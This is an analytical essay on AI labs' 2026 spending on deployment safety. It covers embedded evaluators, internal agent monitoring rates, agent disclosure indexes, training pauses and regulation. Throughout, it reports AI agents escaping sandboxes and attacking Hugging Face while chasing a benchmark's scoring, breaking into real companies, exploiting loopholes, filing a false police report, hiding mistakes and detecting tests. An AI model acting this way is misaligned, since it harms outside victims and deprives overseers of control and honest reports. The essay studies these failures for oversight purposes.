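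More coverage of accidents wouldn't necessarily reward better testing, because a lab that finds and publishes a problem may get worse headlines than one that never looks for one. Coverage would encourage testing more directly if journalists compared how long each lab had tested its model, or reported a missing system card in their launch-day stories.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Even a long test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator also can't find out whether a lab's monitors cover every internal use of a model by sending it prompts. Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded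 evaluation itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally during a fixed period, so its timing did not depend on a launch date. The four labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

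Anthropic went further that autumn by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

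Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom or independence. SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to commercial ties of this kind.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic, because each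 group gets only the access OpenAI considers necessary for its task.

The publication terms at OpenAI are also tighter for what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

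## Is safety in deployment underfunded?

Until the summer of 2026, labs probably put too little effort into isolating and monitoring their own agents during tests. It is less clear that they underfund safety in the products they sell, because the biggest gaps there are at other companies that build agents on the labs' models. People who call safety underfunded can also be making different claims, and much of the evidence supports only one of those claims.

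A lab falls short of society's standard, which includes harm to everyone, if it spends less on safeguards than the public would choose knowing the risks. It falls short of its own standard if it does less than it has said is necessary. It fails the next-dollar test if spending a little more would prevent harm worth more than the extra money.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and each year would prevent $4 million of damage to the lab and $20 million of damage to other people. The public would want it, but the lab would lose $6 million a year by paying for it. Now suppose that only a few engineers could build the safeguard and all of them are busy with equally important work. The public would still want more safety, but another $10 million wouldn't buy it because the shortage would be of engineers.

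### Research on systems in use

Companies publish little research on what their models do once people are using them. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 concern safety and reliability. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to help identify the safety papers and sort them into eight topics, such as alignment, testing, and ethics and bias. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

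About 4% of corporate papers matched those keywords, compared with 6% of academic ones. The corporate figure represents 67 of all 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI, after the researchers credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors. Most of the 1,527 had nothing to do with safety, so the 4% is not a share of safety research.

Probably around 13% of corporate safety research matched the keywords. About 16% of the companies' papers, or 244, concerned safety and reliability. Sixty-seven of the companies' papers matched the keywords, but many of these were not safety research. Only 18% of the finance papers, for example, counted as safety research. The share would be 27% if all 67 had counted. Applying each topic's safety share to the companies' matching papers gives about 32 safety papers, or 13% of 244. This estimate is rough because the safety shares combine companies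 and universities.

Papers on testing show a similar pattern. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to judge which of these papers dealt substantively with systems in use, for instance through user studies or live monitoring. The estimated share ranged from about 15% to 35%, apparently with little difference between companies and universities. That weakens the idea that commercial incentives explain the gap, since universities don't sell chatbots. But universities can hardly study deployed systems when only the companies hold the logs. Strauss and colleagues also blame the view that the model itself is the main source of catastrophic risk. If they are right, some labs would concentrate on model-level safety even without pressure from investors.

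The study provides less evidence about agents, because a paper on sandboxes or permissions would match none of the listed keywords and the sample ends two months before Claude Code became generally available. The researchers found only four papers on moderation and filtering, safeguards that labs use every day. Labs may treat such work as engineering and see no reason to publish it, or may keep it secret from rivals and attackers. The shortage of papers therefore shows that little is publicly known about these safeguards, which matters to the many companies that have to build their own, but it doesn't show how much the labs spend.

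### What agent developers disclose

Product documentation is a more direct source on safeguards than research papers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It checked for public information on 45 points per agent, eight of them about safety, such as sandboxing, internal test results and testing by outsiders. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries across all agents, or 56%.

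| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety points with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools, including coding agents | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers of 25 of the 30 agents published no results from internal safety tests. Only four agents had their own system card, rather than just one for the underlying model. Nine had documented sandboxing or similar isolation, and another nine had no documented guardrails. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, worked with almost no human involvement once a user had started a task, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it.

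The frontier labs disclosed much more about safety than most other agent developers. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety points, and the three agents with documented outside testing all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nearly all the other agents ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. So if poor disclosure reflects poor safeguards, the shortfall in safeguards in 2025 was mostly among the labs' customers.

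The index is better evidence about openness than about spending, because Staufer and colleagues did not test any of the agents' behaviour, and a company can have good safeguards without describing them. They gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry, but only four developers sent substantive comments. The index also leaves out agents that labs use only internally, which caused the worst incidents of 2026.

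### What the labs say they need

Labs have promised safeguards in public policies, so outsiders can compare these promises with what the labs do. In July 2026 seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are a poor measure of safety in deployment. The six graded areas range from current harms to governance and preparations for existential threats, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A lab could therefore improve its permissions and monitoring without raising its grade much. The experts relied on public documents and a company survey, which Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer. Mistral objected that the criteria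 don't suit developers of open models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns buyers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production. The institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies, so it has a reason to grade strictly. It published them on 7 July, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they don't take that attack into account.

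More relevant to underfunding, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. These changes make the labs' own standards hard to use as a test of underfunding, because a lab can meet its standard by lowering it. Still, Anthropic's condition about competitors implies that it would be more cautious if it were not in a race. When Anthropic published its measurements of AI research and oversight in September, it said it expected the numbers to change if labs coordinated their pace, but it didn't say how its safety work would change.

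Labs have also described needs they had not yet met. In its plan for monitoring its internal agents, Google DeepMind predicts that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them" (quoted in Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*). Anthropic concluded after its own incidents that training was not yet enough to make agents safe when they search the web or operate a computer. By that judgement, safeguards outside the model were necessary, and some tests had lacked them.

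Staffing changes also suggest that safety was underfunded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, growing faster after the Hugging Face incident. Such a quick increase after an accident suggests that OpenAI probably decided its earlier level of safety work was too low. It may also have been reacting to politicians and the press, or to new information about what its agents could do.

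### How closely does Anthropic watch its agents?

Anthropic's September measurements give the best public view of a lab's internal monitoring. Mint reports that a monitor checks every agent action on the company's main internal platform, usually within seconds, and that in August it blocked one in 47,000 actions.

The block rate alone doesn't show how well the monitor works. The rate could be low because agents rarely try anything dangerous or because the monitor misses most of what they try. Claude Code's classifier, a different system, caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's user study. If the internal monitor were equally good and every block were correct, about 2,600 dangerous actions would have got past it in August. Some of the blocks were presumably false alarms, which would lower that number, but a real agent's worst actions may be harder to recognise than the study's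 commands, which would raise it.

The system that scans transcripts afterwards flags one or two in every thousand, according to Business Today. That comes to about 100,000 a week, which implies that it scans roughly 50 to 100 million. Only about 50 reach a person, or roughly one in 2,000 of those flagged and one in every one to two million scanned.

Nobody could read 50 million transcripts, so those ratios are not alarming in themselves. The next-dollar test depends on how many serious cases are among the flagged transcripts that people never see. Anthropic could estimate this by having reviewers read a random sample of them. A sample of 1,000 would take one person about three months, at half an hour per transcript. If the reviewers found nothing serious, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 cases a week. If they did find serious cases, hiring more people would almost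 certainly be worthwhile.

The 100% coverage figure also applies to only one platform, so it doesn't measure coverage of tests that run elsewhere. And it describes coverage only in August, after Anthropic had found that its models had broken out of tests.

### What failed in 2026

The two best-known incidents began in cybersecurity tests. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Tom's Guide describes this as an attempt to cheat on a benchmark, but METR's August 2026 investigation concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

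Anthropic found that Claude models had reached the systems of three real organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, a company had the same name as a fictional one in the test, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into its production database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests were misconfigured and that the first dated from April.

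A wider review by Anthropic found that its agents had also exploited weaknesses in websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, while looking for information online. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, which relays a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour to flaws in its training environments, which may have led models to expect a reward for exploiting loopholes.

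| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | Anthropic's web agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Agents pursued the scoring system instead of the set task | Agents acted against real companies as if they were part of the test | Agents used loopholes that training may have rewarded |
| Isolation and configuration | Agents could reach one another and an outside company | Tests that should have been sealed had internet access | Agents worked on the live internet |
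| Monitoring and response | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it | Anthropic disclosed the cases at the end of July, more than three months after the first test | A later review found the problems |

In each case the model misbehaved and the safeguards around it failed to contain the damage. Better training might have prevented all of these incidents, but nobody yet knows how to train a model that never looks for loopholes. The most serious incidents involved a missing safeguard that engineers already know how to put in place, such as cutting a test off from the internet, and that is cheap compared with a training run.

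Slow detection reflects almost as badly on a lab as poor isolation. Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI had established that its own agents were responsible. By contrast, Srikumar and Nguyen recount that when an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March, staff caught it within two hours. Two hours is long enough for serious harm, but much better than a week.

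Most of the known victims were not harmed as customers of the lab, so they couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a more careful supplier. The incidents therefore fit the prediction that labs will spend less on safeguards than society would choose.

### Would more money have helped?

Labs sometimes switch off safeguards to measure the most a model can do, as OpenAI did for its ExploitBench score. An agent's behaviour in such a test is weak evidence about the version that customers use. But this doesn't excuse poor isolation, because the lab knows in advance that, with the safeguards off, the barrier around the test is the only protection left.

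A stronger reply is that rich organisations also misconfigure tests by mistake. Anthropic had plenty of money when its tests turned out to have internet access. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing. If the institute ran that test itself, a public body with no products to launch had a similar problem, which would be evidence that commercial pressure is not the only cause.

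However, organisations can reduce mistakes by paying people to look for them. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 risky tests a year and a second engineer spends an hour before each one confirming that the agents can't reach the internet. That is 1,000 hours, or little more than half of one person's working year. The check would be worth that time even if it prevented only one minor incident in several years. Its absence suggests that the main problem was managers not considering the risk important enough, rather than a lack of money.

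The repairs after the incidents support this view. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests for about a month, moved high-risk ones to stronger isolation, and built a classifier that detects attempts to leave a test. UA.News reports that the new tools blocked scenarios similar to the original incidents. If a lab can build useful protection in weeks, it could probably have built some of it earlier. Still, an incident is easier to prevent once the lab has seen how a similar one happened. Strauss and colleagues likewise criticise many evaluations because tests based on known failures reveal little about new ones.

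Skilled people are harder to get than money. At Anthropic, Claude now writes so much code that human review has become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Monitoring has the same problem. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. A lab that doubled its alerts without improving how it sorts them could make its reviewers less effective.

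Even when engineers are scarce, a lab can still choose where they work. After the incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 of its existing product engineers to security. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that deployment safety had been short of resources, by the lab's own later judgement, and that it had lacked staff time rather than money. The move also took those engineers away from improving products.

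Some safety work is also limited by a lack of knowledge. More engineers can seal a test environment within weeks, but they can't quickly work out how to stop reinforcement learning from rewarding loopholes. Extra money for that problem may take years to produce results, and some of it will be wasted. The result of the next-dollar test is therefore clearest for isolation, configuration checks and faster alerts, where the methods already exist. It is much less certain for alignment research, which accounts for part of the 6% of research compute that Anthropic devotes to safety.

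### The customers' share of the work

Firms that build products on a lab's model have to provide some of the safeguards themselves. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents. HubSpot, the software company that makes Breeze, can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model behind it. The customers decide whether an agent needs approval before it acts, and an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without it.

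Labs also see less of what happens in other companies' products than in their own. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but when customers build agents on its API, it can study only separate actions, not how they combine over time. An action that looks harmless alone, such as reading a customer list, may be the first step of a theft. The company that built the agent is better placed to notice the theft, if it keeps good records.

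New users of Claude Code let the agent carry out every action without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%, according to a summary of Anthropic's research by CFA UK, a body for investment professionals. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to be watching for problems instead of approving each step. That may work for code on a developer's own machine, but it is less suitable for an agent that makes payments, because a person may not be able to reverse them.

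Thorough monitoring can be too expensive for a customer. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would quickly become impractical, and several companies would hold different parts of the record. Real-time classifiers can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. A bank that pays this cost protects its clients, but people who can't see the monitoring won't credit the bank for it.

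A lab could afford the same 20%. If paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, as Gan calculates, serving them cost no more than about $2.4 billion. Adding 20% would have cost up to $480 million, about 3% of revenue for those six months. A lab could spend much less by running a cheap check on all traffic and the expensive one only on suspicious requests.

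Full monitoring would cost roughly $1 billion a year, so it would meet society's standard if it prevented more than $1 billion of harm a year. Cutting the annual chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point would be enough. Whether monitoring could do that depends on how often agents cause harm and how much each incident costs, and labs decide how much of this information to disclose. In September, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that they included models that concealed mistakes, sought credentials without permission and uploaded files to the public internet. No industry-wide rule requires other labs to disclose such incidents.

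## What has made labs spend more on safeguards, and can it last?

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, moved staff and compute to safety, and held back models, mostly after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies could reverse many of these changes within weeks, and both have made earlier promises of caution depend on what their rivals do. Laws could make the changes last, but most existing rules cover model releases, while the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

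### Pauses and transfers

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it stopped reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause at that point. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security.

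OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox again on the weekend of 19–20 September. The upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

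Five days later Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Chen added that OpenAI now monitored all its training runs as well as its deployed models.

Anthropic made its largest changes in November, when it postponed pretraining of its next model from that month to January. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, WPXI reports. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic had also fixed more than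 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It will also try a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which the model won't be allowed to help with research to make future models more capable.

| Lab and month | Work on the model | Work on the system around it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Pause in reinforcement learning | Monitoring that adds about 20% to compute use |
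| Anthropic, August | Pause in riskier training environments | About 150 engineers moved to security, stronger isolation for tests |
| OpenAI, September | Pause in training the latest models | Monitoring of all training runs, paid for from the 5–10% of compute moved to safety |
| Anthropic, November | Better training environments and data, staff moved to alignment | Restricted clusters, security repairs, staff moved to monitoring and safeguards, 14-day limit on internal use |

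Monitoring alone could account for all the compute that Chen described. If it adds 20% to the compute used by every job it covers, then covering jobs that used 25% to 50% of OpenAI's compute would take another 5% to 10% of the total. In that case the whole shift would have gone to deployment-level safety. The shift would be worth $750 million to $1.5 billion a year on the $15 billion cloud bill that Epoch AI expected OpenAI to pay in 2025, and the bill has presumably grown a great deal since. But Chen gave no starting level or end date, so outsiders can't work out safety's total share or tell if OpenAI moves the compute back.

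Which teams lost people matters as much as how many people moved. Anthropic's August transfer took engineers from products, so it replaced one kind of deployment work with another. The dozens who moved later came mainly from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams. This is the clearest case of a lab moving skilled people from building and running models to protecting them, though alignment work is also work on the model.

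### How much does a 14-day wait slow research?

The wait doesn't stop research, because Anthropic's staff can go on using the previous model. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction g, a wait of w days sets the work back by

w × g / (1 + g) days

since the lab loses w × g days of work, measured at the old pace, and then makes it up at the new pace. If a model speeds research up by 10%, the 14-day wait costs little more than one day. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs a week. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would cost five to eight days in the first case and 30 to 45 in the second.

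The two-week wait therefore places little burden on Anthropic now, but the burden would grow if AI took over much more of the research. That is also when outsiders would most want time to examine a new model. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. The wait is longer than the UK AI Security Institute had with several of Anthropic's earlier models, so it could improve outside testing if evaluators get access from the first day.

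### Why the labs acted

Incidents best explain OpenAI's moves. The New York Times reported that, months before the Hugging Face attack, employees had warned executives, including the company's president, Greg Brockman, that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during training. Newsroom America relays the report and a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company recognised a need to move faster. If the report is right, executives knew of the weakness from staff but spent heavily on it only after a public accident. The September pause came within a week of the second escape.

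One lab's accident also led others to look for their own. Nine days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins it had found by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta reported a similar case the following week. Google said in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Given that four-month delay, publicity seems to have mattered as well as the failures themselves.

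Anthropic's November delay is harder to attribute, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he had called on every frontier lab to behave as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and had given two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, might be able to take over much of the internet. The attack probably changed what he thought was necessary, even though it happened at another company.

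Staff put pressure on the labs too. That summer 1,386 people signed a petition whose central request, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. They were asking for rules that would bind all the labs, which suggests they doubted that their own employers would slow down alone.

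Employees can also influence a lab by choosing where to work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a real incentive because experienced researchers are scarcer than money. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may cite a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts people.

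OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers may have weakened this kind of pressure. Around the start of October it fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The three dispute this. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* argues that the remaining employees can't either, so they have reason to hesitate before raising concerns.

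American politicians pushed both for and against slowing AI development. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed development that month and that Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action. But President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without a federal order, so fear of future laws or lawsuits is a more plausible influence than existing federal rules.

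There is little sign that customers caused the change. Amodei mentions them only as an occasional source of pressure for safer practices.

Conviction is the hardest cause to confirm or rule out. Amodei has acted on his convictions before. In the summer of 2022 he held back the first Claude for more safety testing, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after raising $81 billion in its listing. A leader with strong convictions could have chosen that date, but so could one who had been waiting for the money.

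### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original safety promise applied regardless of what its competitors did. In 2024 TIME described the Responsible Scaling Policy as a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until Anthropic had sufficiently robust safety measures. Amodei hoped it would put pressure on other labs to do the same, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise, committing to pause only when it has a significant lead over competitors.

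The November delay went further than this weaker policy seems to require. Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic probably didn't have the kind of lead that would have obliged it to wait. Its leaders deserve credit for waiting anyway, but no published rule would stop them from deciding differently next time.

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its safety requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, sums this up as a rule that OpenAI may have to cut corners if someone else does. That summary leaves out the framework's conditions. OpenAI says it will first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective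 than the rival's. But OpenAI judges whether it has met those conditions.

Exceptions like these can trigger each other. If one lab wrongly believes that a competitor has relaxed its controls and relaxes its own in response, the competitor then has a real reason to relax its controls. Conditional promises can also make labs more careful, as when Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Such promises work better if each lab can check what the others are doing, which is the main commercial argument for letting evaluators in.

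Chen, one of OpenAI's leaders, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI would not take itself far off the frontier, and described its aim as setting a norm for the industry. The August pause shows how short a voluntary slowdown can be. OpenAI resumed its largest planned run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than three weeks before the next escape. Rodriguez says that outside testers had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, partly because it could detect about half the time that it was being tested.

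OpenAI has also reorganised its safety teams often. In July 2026 it merged safety with research as Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A merger might bring safety staff closer to the people who train models, so it need not mean less safety work. But it makes it harder for outsiders to see whether the staff and compute moved in September are still there a year later.

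Shortly before the delay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take 12 months would take six. A six-week delay would extend that to seven and a half months, which is still much faster than Anthropic's pace in 2025.

The safeguards most likely to be cut are those with large running costs, including monitoring and the staff who answer its alerts. The monitoring software already exists, but running it uses compute every day, so a lab under pressure could save money by monitoring less. A lab can also return staff to their old teams or compute to training with one decision, and outsiders might not notice. It would gain very little by undoing 18,000 security repairs, and the restricted clusters are already built.

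### A shared ceiling on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs agreed on shared safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. On 22 November he suggested a common limit on capability that no lab would pass until it could monitor its models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that this is a proposal, not an agreement between companies.

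One measure Pachocki suggested is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's average loss on a fixed set of text, so lower is better. On part of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know which ones.

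A limit on pretraining loss would work poorly on its own. Labs test on different data, so their losses are not comparable, and post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures. The condition for exceeding the limit is the useful part of his idea, because it would give a lab that wants a bigger model a strong reason to pay for better monitoring. For example, labs might have to develop an alternative to systems that look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning. They would have no such reason to improve permissions, isolation and incident response unless they added these to the conditions.

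### Government control of releases

The US government has already held back frontier models. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Officials approved access customer by customer during a preview period, because of the same cybersecurity concerns that had led them to block Anthropic's Fable earlier that month. Hashim welcomes the intervention but criticises the lack of defined standards for what makes a model safe to release.

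This kind of control is itself a deployment safeguard, because it determines who may use a model, but it doesn't cover a lab's own tests. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, and two days later its agents attacked Hugging Face from inside an evaluation. A government that controls only releases can even increase the danger if it leads labs to use powerful models internally for longer before releasing them.

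A change in Amodei's proposals addresses this gap. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* used aviation as its model. Qualified third parties would test powerful models for four kinds of risk (cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others), and the government could block deployment of a model with unacceptable risks. By November, he wanted companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they trained a new frontier model or used it internally, and regulators to have the power to block those steps as well. This would require regulators who understand training runs and can decide before a run ends, which is far more demanding than inspecting a finished product.

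The European Commission has broad powers on paper. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate those models and protect them from theft, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

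The fine is a weaker deterrent for a company that grows as fast as Anthropic. Three per cent of its 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, less than its average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Losing the European market would hurt much more. But the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably couldn't have acted on the test environments that failed in 2026. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, but signing is voluntary.

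### Audits and certificates

American states have mostly relied on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026, goes beyond disclosure by bringing in outside auditors.

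If auditors check a lab against its own published plan, the lab can pass by promising very little. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that labs will submit one document for the law and keep another for their real decisions. To improve safety in deployment, a legal standard would have to set requirements for isolation, monitoring and response times, and let auditors test them. An auditor could, for instance, start an unannounced drill in which an agent tries to leave its sandbox, and measure how long the staff take to notice.

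California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over harm. This would have given labs a financial reason to seek certification, and certifiers could have included deployment safeguards in their criteria. However, developers could have chosen among competing certifiers, who might have attracted business by being lenient. The defence would also have reduced the pressure on labs to do more than certification required. Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, which would rule out such a defence.

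The White House accord on superintelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, needs no new law. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Internal controls could well include monitoring and isolation, so the accord may affect labs' daily work more than a rule about releases would. But it is legally unenforceable, so a company that breaks it risks only bad publicity and the government's displeasure.

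### Evaluators with desks

Evaluators embedded at OpenAI could check Chen's claim that the company now monitors all its training runs. They could also see who reads the alerts and what happens next, which a regulator couldn't do just by reading a safety plan.

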